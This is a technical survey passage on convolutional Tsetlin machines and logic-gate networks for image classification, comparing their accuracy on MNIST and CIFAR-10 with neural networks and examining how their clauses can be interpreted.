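What a pattern indicates can depend on where it appears. A horizontal stroke near the top of a digit suggests a 5 or a 7, while the same stroke at the bottom suggests a 2. Each patch therefore includes extra bits that encode its position as a thermometer code. *An All-digital 8.6-nJ/Frame 65-nm Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator* uses 18 position bits in each direction, which makes 100 + 36 = 136 bits per patch, or 272 literals. As a result, a sliding clause needs about a sixth as many automata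 as a flat one.

A clause can use the position bits to limit where it matches. If it includes "column above 8" and "NOT column above 12", it can match only when the window starts in columns 9 to 12. If it includes no position literals, it can match anywhere. Training determines these limits, if any, separately for each clause.

Granmo and colleagues tested the position bits on a task with 4×4 images and a 2×2 window. An image belongs to class 1 if its top right corner shows a diagonal line, and to class 0 if the corner shows a horizontal or vertical line. The other pixels are random, and 40 percent of the training labels are wrong. A clause that matched one of the two diagonals but ignored position would also match elsewhere by chance in roughly 40 percent of the images. The convolutional Tsetlin machine averaged 99.99 percent accuracy, so it learned to use position. A simple convolutional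 network reached 91.05 percent.

### Learning from one patch at a time

Feedback depends on which literals are true, and these vary between patches. The machine picks one patch at random from those that the clause matches, and applies Type I or Type II feedback to that patch's literals. If the clause matches nowhere, it can only get Type Ib feedback, which doesn't need a patch. Granmo and colleagues chose the patch at random so that different clauses would learn different parts of the image.

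Correcting a false match can take longer in a convolutional machine than in a flat one. Suppose a clause for the digit 7 matches an image of a 2 in three patches. Type II feedback pushes the clause toward including a literal that is false in one of those patches, but that literal may be true in the other two. The clause would then still match the image and need further corrections.

Sliding also makes training slower. Thambawita and colleagues timed an older C library on a single processor thread, with 2,000 weighted clauses per class. One pass through MNIST took 7.4 seconds with flat clauses and 354 seconds with sliding ones.

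### More clauses, smaller gains

Granmo and colleagues measured MNIST accuracy with six numbers of clauses. The last column converts it into mistakes on the 10,000 test images:

| Clauses per class | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 98.82 | 118 |
| 500 | 98.98 | 102 |
| 1,000 | 99.14 | 86 |
| 2,000 | 99.22 | 78 |
| 4,000 | 99.28 | 72 |
| 8,000 | 99.33 | 67 |

The first 750 extra clauses per class remove 32 mistakes, and the next 7,000 remove only 19. This is probably because the first clauses cover the common ways of writing each digit, which leaves later ones with rare shapes that each occur in a few test images. Many of the added clauses also repeat existing patterns, because users tend to raise the target T along with the number of clauses. The room for improvement is also small, since the best neural networks in the same comparison still made 40 mistakes.

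These accuracies are averages over the last 100 of 250 passes through the training data. The often-quoted 99.40 percent is the highest test accuracy after any single pass, so it slightly overstates the model's performance.

Newer software gives similar results. Thambawita and colleagues got 99.11 percent with 2,000 clauses per class. In a separate experiment with 1,000 to 64,000 clauses per class, accuracy stayed between 99.02 and 99.29 percent as long as batches had at most 64 images. They also trained a version that uses all eight bits of each grey level, but it did no better, with 98.83 to 99.12 percent for small batches. This fits the earlier evidence that one bit per pixel is enough for digits, though the eight bits of a grey level are an awkward encoding for clauses.

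The chip described in the accelerator paper has only 128 clauses, shared by all ten digits, and classifies 97.42 percent of MNIST images correctly. The whole model takes up 5,632 bytes.

### Why photographs are harder

A convolutional Tsetlin machine has a single layer. Each clause describes one patch, and the OR over patches discards where the clause matched and how often. No clause can require an ear in one patch and an eye in a patch below it. The machine can only add separate votes for the ear and the eye, so the total is the same if they appear in the wrong arrangement, unless the clauses fix their positions in the image. Convolutional neural networks and convolutional gate networks handle arrangements in later layers, which combine the maps from earlier layers.

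Fixed positions work well when the subject is always in the same place, as in MNIST, and they may also work for portraits. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* reports an F1 score of 86.56 percent on CelebA, a collection of colour photographs of celebrities' faces. The F1 score penalises both missed and false detections. The neural network ResNet50 scored only slightly higher, at 88.07 percent, so colour alone is not the main obstacle.

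The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 vary widely in position, size and angle. In a 2020 master's thesis, Mathisen and Smørvik tested several kinds of Tsetlin machine on the dataset, using edge maps and one-bit thresholds. The convolutional machine did best, with 60.7 percent accuracy.

### Switching off clauses during training

The next large improvement came from Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2021), in *Drop Clause*. Before each pass through the training images, their method switches off each clause with probability p. Only the remaining clauses vote and learn during that pass. The finished machine uses all its clauses. The idea comes from dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training.

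A possible reason this helps is that when some clauses are off, the rest keep learning from images that the full machine already classifies confidently, and they may find other patterns in them. The CIFAR-10 machine had a target T of 48,000, the sum at which an image stops triggering feedback for its own class. If half the clauses are off, a sum of 48,000 falls to about 24,000, and the rule for selecting clauses gives each remaining clause feedback with probability (48,000 − 24,000)/96,000 = 0.25.

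These are the accuracies in percent for different values of p:

| p | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3 | 69.3 | 35.5 |
| 0.1 | 99.3 | 70.5 | 39.5 |
| 0.25 | 99.45 | 73.2 | 42.6 |
| 0.5 | 99.35 | 75.1 | 45.2 |
| 0.75 | 98.2 | 72.6 | 40.8 |

On CIFAR-10, switching off half the clauses with Drop Clause raised accuracy by 5.8 points from 69.3 percent and cut the time for one pass from 62 to 33 seconds. The accuracy gain on MNIST was tiny. The 69.3 percent baseline seems typical for one adaptive threshold per colour value, since Grønningsæter and colleagues got 70.2 percent with a similar number of clauses.

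Drop Clause also made the MNIST machine less sensitive to image distortion. Sharma and colleagues applied one of 15 distortions, such as blur, rotation or fog, to about half the test images. Accuracy fell to 88.12 percent without Drop Clause and to 91.75 percent with it. If accuracy on the undistorted images was unchanged, accuracy on the distorted ones was about 77 percent without Drop Clause and 84 percent with it.

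### Combining machines with different inputs

In *TMComposites*, Granmo (2023) trained several Tsetlin machines separately, each with its own encoding of the images, and added up their class sums. He calls the result a composite.

The class sums need rescaling first, because a machine with more votes would otherwise drown out the others. For each machine t, let αₜ be the difference between its largest and smallest class sums over all classes and all images in the set. If cₜ is the machine's class sum for one class and one image, the composite's score for that class is

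c₁/α₁ + c₂/α₂ + … + cᵣ/αᵣ,

where r is the number of machines. The class with the highest score wins.

Suppose the class sums of machine A range from −300 to 500, so α is 800, and those of machine B range from −40 to 60, so α is 100. For one photograph they give:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A, class sum | 120 | 160 |
| Machine B, class sum | 30 | 10 |
| Machine A, divided by 800 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
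| Machine B, divided by 100 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Composite score | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The composite outputs "cat" because machine B's 20-vote lead for "cat" is a fifth of its range, while machine A's 40-vote lead for "dog" is only a twentieth of its range. Without rescaling, "dog" would win by 170 votes to 150.

Because α depends on the whole set of images, the decision for one image can change when others in the set change. Calculating α once, for example on the training images, and storing it with the model makes decisions repeatable. Anyone can then recompute a decision exactly, although this involves fractions as well as Boolean operations and counting.

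### Class sums as a measure of confidence

A composite can work only if a machine's class sums are larger when it is more likely to be right. Granmo checked this on CIFAR-100 by ranking the test images by their highest class sum. Accuracy rose with this sum and reached 100 percent for the most confident predictions.

*Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* derives the connection from the training rules. Suppose that a proportion P of the images with a certain pattern belong to the class. The two types of feedback balance when

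P · (1 − v/T)/2 = (1 − P) · (1 + v/T)/2,

which simplifies to v = T(2P − 1). A class sum of T then corresponds to P = 1, a sum of 0 to P = 0.5, and a sum of −T to P = 0.

The paper tested this in July 2025 on a single convolutional machine with 2,000 clauses per class, which classified 65 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It converted each class sum into a probability and divided the highest probability by the total for all ten classes. The result was at least 0.6 for 1,231 of the 10,000 test images, and the machine classified 93.2 percent of those correctly. Dividing by the total matters because several classes can have high sums at once. For example, both "ship" and "automobile" had sums above T for one photograph of a ship.

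The derivation also suggests rescaling the machines in a composite more simply, by dividing each class sum by that machine's T. This would make α unnecessary. Granmo listed other ways of rescaling as an open question.

### What a second machine adds

Granmo's composite had four members with 2,000 clauses per class each. One used adaptive thresholds, two used colour thermometers with different window sizes, and one used gradient histograms. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10:

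| Machines | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Thresholds, 10×10 window | 57.0 |
| Colour thermometers, 3×3 window | 62.1 |
| Colour thermometers, 4×4 window | 62.7 |
| Gradient histograms | 63.5 |
| Thresholds and 4×4 colour | 68.7 |
| Thresholds and both colour machines | 71.7 |
| All four | 75.1 |

The composite beat its best member by 11.6 points and matched Drop Clause. Granmo attributes the gain to specialisation. He writes that the threshold machine was most confident about images with large structures, and the colour machine about images with coloured textures. His evidence is rather thin, consisting of a handful of example photographs.

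Specialisation probably explains only part of the gain. The two colour machines have the same encoding and almost the same window, yet adding the second raised accuracy by three points. Combining imperfect classifiers usually helps even when they are similar, because some of their mistakes are accidental and cancel out.

### Twenty-two machines

Grønningsæter and colleagues extended the composite to 22 machines in 2024. They used seven encodings, with three window sizes for each of the two kinds of colour thermometer, which makes eleven designs. They trained each design once on the original images and once with mirrored copies added. The accuracies are averages over the last 25 passes:

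| Clauses per class in each machine | Clauses in all 22 machines | Best single machine (%) | Composite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 440,000 | 65.4 | 79.5 |
| 4,000 | 880,000 | 66.9 | 80.6 |
| 8,000 | 1.76 million | 69.1 | 81.5 |
| 16,000 | 3.52 million | 71.7 | 82.2 |
| 32,000 | 7.04 million | 73.7 | 82.7 |
| 64,000 | 14.08 million | 75.4 | 82.8 |

The totals assume that the published clause numbers are per class. The paper reports its results only in "clauses", but it defines a separate group of n clauses for each class, as Granmo does. The 2025 machine supports this reading because, with 2,000 clauses per class, colour thermometers and a 3×3 window, it reached 65 percent, close to the 63.6 percent that Grønningsæter and colleagues report for the same window and "2,000 clauses". If their 2,000 clauses were divided among the ten classes, each class would have only 200, and their machine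 would probably have done much worse. Counted per class, the full composite has 22 × 10 × 64,000 = 14.08 million clauses.

Adding clauses improves accuracy much more when they are spread across varied machines than when they enlarge a single one. The 22 smallest machines together have 440,000 clauses and reach 79.5 percent accuracy, while the best single machine has 640,000 and reaches 75.4 percent. Making all 22 machines 32 times larger adds only 3.3 percentage points, of which the last doubling contributes 0.1.

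Part of the reason is that the members gain more accuracy than the composite as the machines get larger. From the smallest size to the largest, the best member improves by 10 points, and the gap between it and the composite shrinks from 14.1 points to 7.4. Each larger machine presumably learns more of the patterns that the other members already supplied to the composite.

Mirrored copies raised the largest histogram machine's accuracy from 67.5 to 68.5 percent, but they lowered the best colour machine's accuracy from 75.4 to 74.1 percent and made it fluctuate more between passes.

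The composite could perhaps be made smaller or more accurate. Every member has roughly equal influence, so an edge-map machine with 60.6 percent accuracy counts about as much as a colour machine with 75.4 percent. Grønningsæter and colleagues report results only for the full composite of 22 machines, so it is unclear how many are needed. Their settings do not include Drop Clause, although it added almost six points to a single machine.

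The composite is so large that its decisions would take a very long time to follow by hand. If the windows move one pixel at a time, the 22 machines process a total of 14,844 patches per photograph. Each machine has 640,000 clauses, so this requires up to 9.5 billion clause tests. At one test per second, a person would need about 300 years, compared with nearly two years for the gates of the largest convolutional gate network.

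### Clauses that pass messages

The graph Tsetlin machine is an attempt to add the missing layers. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026; first published in July 2025) represents an input as nodes joined by edges. Each clause has one part per layer. The first part tests a node's properties and, if they match, sends a message along the edges to neighbouring nodes. The second part can then require or forbid certain messages. With patches as nodes, a clause could in principle require an eye in one patch and an ear in the next.

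The paper's CIFAR-10 experiment does not test this, because its nodes have no edges and so no messages pass between patches. The machine works much like an ordinary convolutional one with shared clauses. It reached 70.28 percent accuracy, compared with 66.42 percent for the ordinary machine, but its input included colour thermometers as well as the adaptive thresholds that both machines used. The paper attributes the gain to this additional input. On MNIST, where neither machine had additional input, the graph machine did slightly worse, with 98.42 percent against 98.93 percent.

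The same paper does use edges on a version of MNIST that divides each digit into irregular regions of similar brightness and connects neighbouring regions. Its accuracy was 88 to 89 percent, while two older graph neural networks scored 75.62 and 91.11 percent. Nobody seems to have published a test of connected patches on colour photographs.

The 2024 composite's 82.8 percent still appears to be the best CIFAR-10 result for a Tsetlin machine. Both the accelerator paper and *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* gave it as the best in 2025, and there is no sign of a higher result from 2026.

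## Comparing their accuracy with convolutional networks

Granmo and colleagues call the convolutional Tsetlin machine competitive with simple four-layer convolutional networks, and Petersen and colleagues claim that LogicTreeNet matches binary neural networks while using far fewer gates. Neither group claims to match convolutional networks in general, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranges from about 82 percent to well over 95 percent. Because of this range, calling a model "as accurate as a convolutional network" means little unless the network is specified.

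Accuracy gaps are easier to judge as numbers of mistakes. Both datasets have 10,000 test images, so 0.01 percentage points is one image. An accuracy of 99.35 percent means 65 mistakes, nearly 50 percent more than the 44 at 99.56 percent, although the two accuracies differ by only 0.21 percentage points.

### MNIST

Granmo and colleagues take most of their neural network figures, including those for the 18-layer residual network PreActResNet-18, from Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2018), *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature*. The strongest result in the table comes from An, Lee and colleagues (2020), *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*, who combined the votes of many small networks.

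| Model | Year | Figure from | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINN, a fully connected binary network | 2017 | Petersen and colleagues | 98.86 | 114 |
| Simple convolutional network | 2018 | Granmo and colleagues | 99.06 | 94 |
| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | 2019 | Granmo and colleagues | 99.33 | 67 |
| LogicTreeNet, largest | 2024 | Petersen and colleagues | 99.35 | 65 |
| Convolutional network of single gates | 2026 | Wang and colleagues | 99.38 | 62 |
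| Tsetlin machine with Drop Clause | 2021 | Sharma and colleagues | 99.45 | 55 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 2018 | Granmo and colleagues | 99.56 | 44 |
| Ensemble of small convolutional networks | 2020 | An and colleagues | up to 99.91 | 9 |

The best Tsetlin machine and the best logic-gate network differ by only seven mistakes. Both are more accurate than the simple convolutional network and less accurate than the residual network.

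MNIST leaves little room for models to differ, so harder images in the same format are more informative. Granmo and colleagues also tested the convolutional Tsetlin machine on Kuzushiji-MNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). These are the mistakes per 10,000 test images:

| Model | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 488 | 930 |
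| Convolutional Tsetlin machine | 392 | 882 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 218 | 800 |

The models rank in the same order of accuracy on all three datasets. On the Japanese characters, which people write in several distinct ways, the Tsetlin machine makes 80 percent more mistakes than the residual network.

### CIFAR-10

A simple convolutional network reaches 82 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and 89 percent with it, according to Krizhevsky's page for the dataset. The standard residual network comes from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Their 110-layer network averaged 93.39 percent over five runs, with a best of 93.57 percent.

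The most accurate model in the table is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how to combine information from them. The original paper, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), reports 99.50 percent accuracy for the version with 632 million parameters. Grønningsæter and colleagues list 99.9 percent, which is too high and would mean 10 mistakes in 10,000 test images instead of 50. The model was also trained on about 300 million other labelled images before it was trained on CIFAR-10.

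| Model | Year | Figure from | Accuracy (%) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single Tsetlin machine | 2024 | Grønningsæter and colleagues | 75.4 | 2,460 |
| Simple convolutional network, no augmentation | about 2011 | Krizhevsky | 82 | 1,800 |
| Composite of 22 Tsetlin machines | 2024 | Grønningsæter and colleagues | 82.8 | 1,720 |
| XNOR-Net, a binary network | 2017 | Petersen and colleagues | 86.28 | 1,372 |
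| LogicTreeNet, largest | 2024 | Petersen and colleagues | 86.29 | 1,371 |
| Simple convolutional network, with augmentation | about 2011 | Krizhevsky | 89 | 1,100 |
| Most accurate binary network in the LogicTreeNet comparison | 2019 | Petersen and colleagues | 91 | 900 |
| 110-layer residual network, average | 2015 | He and colleagues | 93.39 | 661 |
| *ResoLUT*, lookup tables converted from a neural network | 2026 | *ResoLUT* | 95.66 | 434 |
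| Vision transformer | 2020 | Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 99.50 | 50 |

The largest LogicTreeNet makes about twice as many mistakes as the 2015 residual network, and the Tsetlin composite makes 2.6 times as many. *ResoLUT* is more accurate than that network, but its accuracy comes from a neural network, so it is little evidence of what gates can learn from images on their own.

### Gaps that chance could explain

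A different set of 10,000 test images would give a slightly different accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n images, the standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At 99.35 percent this is 0.08 percentage points, or about 8 images. At 86.29 percent it is 0.34 points, or about 34 images.

For the gap between two models, what matters is the number of images that exactly one of them gets wrong. If there are d such images, the standard error of the gap is about √d images. Papers usually publish only totals, so a reader has to assume the largest possible d, in which the two models never make the same mistake. This gives the largest possible standard error:

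| Comparison | Gap (images) | Standard error, at most | Gap ÷ standard error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: LogicTreeNet and convolutional Tsetlin machine | 2 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| MNIST: Drop Clause and PreActResNet-18 | 11 | 9.9 | 1.1 |
| MNIST: LogicTreeNet and PreActResNet-18 | 21 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| MNIST: convolutional Tsetlin machine and simple convolutional network | 27 | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10: LogicTreeNet and XNOR-Net | 1 | 52 | 0.0 |
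| CIFAR-10: Tsetlin composite and LogicTreeNet | 349 | 56 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-10: LogicTreeNet and 110-layer residual network | 710 | 45 | 15.7 |

Researchers usually treat a gap of at least two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance. The two large CIFAR-10 gaps are far larger than that. On MNIST, the accuracies of LogicTreeNet and the Tsetlin machine are indistinguishable, and the gap between LogicTreeNet and the residual network is borderline.

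The gap between LogicTreeNet and the residual network is probably real, because classifiers tend to fail on the same badly written digits. If LogicTreeNet also misclassified all 44 images that the residual network got wrong, the two would differ in correctness on only 21 images. The standard error would then be 4.6 images, making the gap 4.6 standard errors. Publishing each model's answer for every test image would settle the question.

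Small improvements within one family of models call for the same caution. Grønningsæter and colleagues note that their best single Tsetlin machine reached 75.4 percent, beating the previous record of 75.1 percent. The difference is 30 images, with a standard error of up to 70 images.

### Peaks, averages and lucky seeds

The standard error covers luck in the choice of test images but not in training, where different random seeds produce different models. Fojcik and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network five times and found standard deviations of up to 0.3 points. The largest MNIST LogicTreeNet averaged 99.29 percent over individual runs, with a spread of 0.06 points, so a typical run makes about 71 mistakes instead of the published 65.

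Accuracy varies with the random seed, so choosing the best of many runs gives a higher figure. *A Tsetlin Machine Image Classification Accelerator on a Flexible Substrate* (2025) reports results for 500 ten-class machines that differed only in their random seed. They averaged 98 percent accuracy, and the best reached 98.5 percent, the same figure the paper gives for its full-scale model. A compact version with a fifth as many clauses averaged 89 percent, and its best run reached 93 percent.

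Selecting a model is legitimate if its accuracy is reported on different images from those used to select it. Petersen and colleagues set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and 10,000 MNIST training images for choosing models, and kept the test images for the final measurement. The reported accuracy is therefore fair for the chosen network, though someone else may get a lower figure from a single training run.

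Accuracy also varies from one pass through the training data to the next. On MNIST, the convolutional Tsetlin machine makes 67 mistakes at its average accuracy and 60 at its peak, so using the peak would close about a third of the gap to PreActResNet-18. However, that means using the test results to decide when to stop training.

The choice of when to stop training affects the accuracy of some models more than others. In one set of experiments, Thambawita and colleagues compared test accuracy after the final training pass with test accuracy after the pass that did best on held-out images. The two never differed by more than 0.19 points for convolutional Tsetlin machines, but accuracy after the final pass was up to 1.72 points lower for flat ones, even with batch sizes that normally trained well.

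Two published figures for convolutional Tsetlin machines with 2,000 clauses per class show how many details can differ at once:

| | Granmo and colleagues | Thambawita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy (%) | 99.22 | 99.11 |
| Mistakes | 78 | 89 |
| Runs | 1 | 5 |
| Passes through the training data | 250 | 30 |
| Accuracy measured | average of last 100 passes | after the final pass |
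| Black-and-white conversion | adaptive threshold | fixed threshold |

Longer training or the adaptive threshold may explain the lower figure, but a difference of 11 images could also be due to chance. The newer software probably did not cause it, because runs with older libraries scored between 98.94 and 99.12 percent under the same rules.

### Altered images, ready-made features and ensembles

Data augmentation alone accounts for seven points of accuracy between the two simple convolutional networks in the CIFAR-10 table, twice the gap between LogicTreeNet and the Tsetlin composite. Studies of logic-gate networks also differ in their use of augmentation. On CIFAR-100, Rüttgers and colleagues used random crops and mirror images, while Brändle and colleagues used no augmentation, so their accuracies are not comparable even when the network designs are similar.

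The best Boolean models on CIFAR-10 also used preprocessing or training aids that the simple convolutional network did not. The largest LogicTreeNet used edge detectors and a teacher model, and some members of the Tsetlin composite received edge maps or gradient histograms instead of colours.

An ensemble also has an advantage over any single model. The composite scored more than seven points higher than its best member, and *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* reports only 60 to 70 percent accuracy for a single convolutional machine, depending on its size. Comparing 22 Tsetlin machines with one neural network is a reasonable way to show what Tsetlin machines can achieve, but it is an unfair test of the two learning methods because neural networks can form ensembles too.

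### Settings tuned on the test images

Grønningsæter and colleagues ran an automatic search that tried 50 settings for each encoding, trained a Tsetlin machine for five passes with each setting, and kept the most accurate. Their paper describes only the usual training and test sets, with no separate images for tuning, so the search may have used the test set. Choosing settings by test accuracy is, in effect, training a little on the test images.

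Choosing the best of 50 settings could inflate the reported accuracy only slightly. At 60 percent accuracy, the standard error is about half a percentage point. If all 50 settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best-scoring one would appear about 1.1 points more accurate than it was. The real inflation would be smaller because the settings were tested on the same images and the final machines were retrained from scratch. Even a full point would not change how the composite ranks against LogicTreeNet or the residual network.

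Drop Clause has a similar weakness on MNIST, since 99.45 percent is the best result from five dropping rates.

### Baselines that change when someone retrains them

Copying an old accuracy from an earlier paper can exaggerate a new method's improvement. When Wang and colleagues retrained the randomly wired networks of 2022 on CIFAR-10 under their own conditions, all three sizes did better than originally published:

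| Gates | Published in 2022 (%) | Retrained (%) | Learned connections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 51.27 | 52.84 | 56.13 |
| 512,000 | 57.39 | 59.90 | 62.84 |
| 1.28 million | 60.78 | 62.57 | 64.53 |

The method for learning connections scored an average of 2.73 points higher than the retrained networks. The gain would have appeared to be 4.69 points if the comparison had used the published figures.

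Retrained baselines can also be too weak. Wang and colleagues reproduced the medium LogicTreeNet's accuracy of about 71 percent, but Brändle and colleagues got only 65.23 percent from a slightly modified version. *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* reports 68.56 percent for a network with more than twice as many first-layer kernels as the medium one, while the original network of nearly that width reached 80.17 percent. Part of this 12-point gap may come from the teacher and edge detectors, which the original used but the newer paper does not appear to use. Weaker training probably contributed too, because the retrained network also did worse than the original medium network, which had no teacher or edge detectors.

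A comparison can also understate the neural network's accuracy by restricting its input. Brändle and colleagues trained their networks for MNIST-like images on grey levels, but by default tested them on images reduced to one bit per pixel. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduction lowered the accuracy of a fully connected neural network from 88.80 to 78.63 percent and that of the logic gate network from 88.90 to 78.35 percent. The two are about equally accurate on either input, but the finished logic gate network needs bits as input to run on real gates, while the neural network can keep the grey levels. The practical comparison is therefore 78.35 percent for the logic gate network against 88.80 percent for the neural network.

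Most of that ten-point gap probably comes from training on one kind of image and testing on another. The convolutional Tsetlin machine was both trained and tested on one-bit images of clothes, and it reached 91.18 percent accuracy.

### Which networks they equal

The results support the claims that logic-gate networks and Tsetlin machines can match small or binary networks in accuracy. On MNIST, both are at least as accurate as the simple convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, the largest LogicTreeNet matches XNOR-Net to within one image, although Petersen and colleagues take XNOR-Net's accuracy from a public reimplementation. LogicTreeNet's accuracy also falls between those of the simple convolutional network with and without augmentation. The Tsetlin composite is about as accurate as that network without augmentation.

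Both papers also report smaller models. XNOR-Net needs 1.78 billion gates, 29 times as many as LogicTreeNet. The convolutional Tsetlin machine with 99.33 percent accuracy on MNIST takes up 2.1 megabytes, compared with 8.8 for a network with three convolutional layers and 19.4 for a residual network. The neural network sizes assume 32 bits per weight. With 8 bits, the residual network would shrink to 4.8 megabytes, much closer to the Tsetlin machine but still larger.

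Petersen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that every known network with fewer than 4 billion gates was less accurate than their largest one. That is no longer true, because the compact *ResoLUT* network reaches 90.04 percent accuracy with 0.67 billion gate operations.

None of these researchers claim to match the best networks. Granmo and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare a one-layer machine with a simple convolutional network, and report that residual networks outperform their machine. That comparison is a sensible way to measure progress in a young method, but someone choosing a classifier for photographs will also want to know how it compares with stronger networks. Grønningsæter and colleagues say that interpretable methods fall short of the vision transformer, and *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* says in October 2026 that logic gate networks still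 lag behind convolutional networks and transformers.

The gap depends on the dataset. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* reports that a Tsetlin machine came within two points of a residual network on CelebA's portraits. On CIFAR-10, the best logic gate network trained from scratch makes 27 times as many mistakes as the vision transformer.

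### Beyond CIFAR-10

In September 2025, Brändle and colleagues tested logic gate networks on ImageNet-32, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32×32 pixels. With a suitable temperature, the networks came close to a fully connected neural network on up to about 100 classes, but none matched it on more classes than that. Doubling the layers to 512,000 gates made no significant difference. The study did not include convolutional neural networks, which would have been a harder test.

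*Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks* reports results on several other image datasets. Its best design reached 13.35 percent accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and 34.26 percent on photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The 62.46 percent it reports on CIFAR-100 looks too high, because the same design reached only 70.28 percent on CIFAR-10, and Brändle and colleagues got at most 30.96 percent on CIFAR-100 with a convolutional logic gate network.

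The same paper tested the design on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. The classes are the ten digits, as in MNIST, but the digits appear in colour, in many typefaces and against real walls and doors. Accuracy was 77.00 percent, compared with 99.10 percent on MNIST.

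## Reading the clauses of a trained Tsetlin machine

A trained Tsetlin machine is a list of clauses that anyone can print. How much a reader learns from the list depends on what the clauses contain, how many there are and how their votes combine.

### One clause

Granmo and colleagues printed ten clauses from their convolutional MNIST machine. One of them votes for the digit 0 and describes its upper left part. These are the bottom five rows of its 10×10 window, where 1 means ink, 0 means blank paper and a star means that either will do:

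```
0 0 0 0 0 0 * * * 1
0 0 0 * * 0 * 1 1 1
0 * 0 0 * * 1 1 1 *
* * * * * 1 1 1 * 0
0 0 * * 1 1 * * 0 0
```

The five rows above these contain only 0s and stars. In total, the clause requires ink at 12 pixels and blank paper at about 50, and leaves the rest free. The 1s form a band that slopes down from right to left, which is the upper-left curve of a 0. The clause also limits the window's starting position to six columns and three rows, or 18 of the 361 possible positions.

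The paper describes an adaptive threshold for each pixel, which would turn large blank areas into 1s. The empty corner in this clause is all 0s, so the printed clauses probably come from images with a fixed threshold. Anyone reading clauses needs to check which threshold was used, because under the adaptive method a 1 does not always mean ink.

"The upper left curve of a 0" is a natural name for this clause, but it is less precise than the clause itself. The clause fails at a position if any of the roughly 60 required pixels differs, so many 0s with such a curve will not match it. Some 6s, 8s and 9s have a similar curve and might match. The clause is therefore weak evidence for a 0, and the decision depends on how many other clauses support the same class.

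Another of the ten clauses shows the crossbar of a 4 running into its stem, and four of the ten together outline a complete 0. Granmo and colleagues say they selected the examples to show how patterns combine into digits. They printed ten of the machine's 80,000 clauses (8,000 per class). These examples show that some clauses are recognisable but don't establish that most are.

### Counting literals

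Reading clauses one at a time is impractical when there are thousands of them, as Blakely and Granmo (2020), in *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, pointed out. They proposed counting literals instead. The importance of a literal for a class is

(number of clauses that vote for the class and include the literal) / m,

where m is the number of clauses. To explain a single prediction, they count only the clauses that also match the input. Their rankings of input features broadly agreed with those of SHAP, a popular method for estimating how much each input contributes to a prediction.

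These counts do not record which literals occur together. In the 2×2 images, pixels a and b form the top row, and c and d form the bottom row. One machine could detect vertical strokes with the clauses "a AND c" and "b AND d", and another could detect diagonals with "a AND d" and "b AND c". Both machines would have the same counts, because each uses every pixel exactly once.

### Explaining one decision

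In a convolutional machine, a literal has no fixed position because its clause slides across the image. *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (October 2025) maps each clause that votes for the class back to all the patches it matches. At each patch, it adds the clause's weight to the pixels that must be 1 and subtracts it from the pixels that must be 0.

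Suppose three clauses match, with weights of 30, 12 and 5. If the two heavier ones require ink at the same pixel, that pixel gets +42. If the third requires an adjacent pixel to be blank, the adjacent pixel gets −5. The picture shows positive values in red and negative values in blue. Pixels where no matching clause has a literal are black.

The paper gives a good reason for combining clauses in this way, which is that individual clauses cannot explain a prediction unless one considers how they interact. But the combined picture is not an exact account of the vote, for several reasons:

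- It leaves out clauses that vote against the class, although these may have decided the result.
- A clause votes once even if it matches many patches, but the picture adds its literals at every match. A clause that matches plain skin at 200 places in a portrait counts 200 times.
- A clause with 60 literals marks ten times as many pixels as one with six, even if both have the same weight.
- The method scales red and blue separately, each by its own largest value. If the extremes are +200 and −50, then +100 and −25 appear equally strong.

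The pictures for MNIST look like the digits they explain because a clause matches only if its literals agree with the image, so every red mark falls on ink and every blue mark on blank paper. Even random clauses would trace the digit if enough of them matched, so the resemblance is not evidence that the machine has learned the shapes of digits. The useful information is which parts of the digit have strong marks and which have none.

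### A picture of a whole class

To summarise a class, the method in the same paper combines all the clauses that vote for it, whether or not they match a particular image. Most of these clauses can match at a range of positions, so there is no single place to draw them. During training, the method counts how often each clause matches at each position. It then draws the clause at all its permitted positions, more strongly where it matched more often, and multiplies the result by the clause's weight.

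The paper calls the result approximate and says that an exact picture is impossible. Drawing a pattern at many positions blurs it. Like the literal counts, the sum also does not show which pixels belong to the same clause. If some people write a 7 with a bar through the stem and others leave it out, the class picture mixes the two forms and may not match the way anyone writes the digit.

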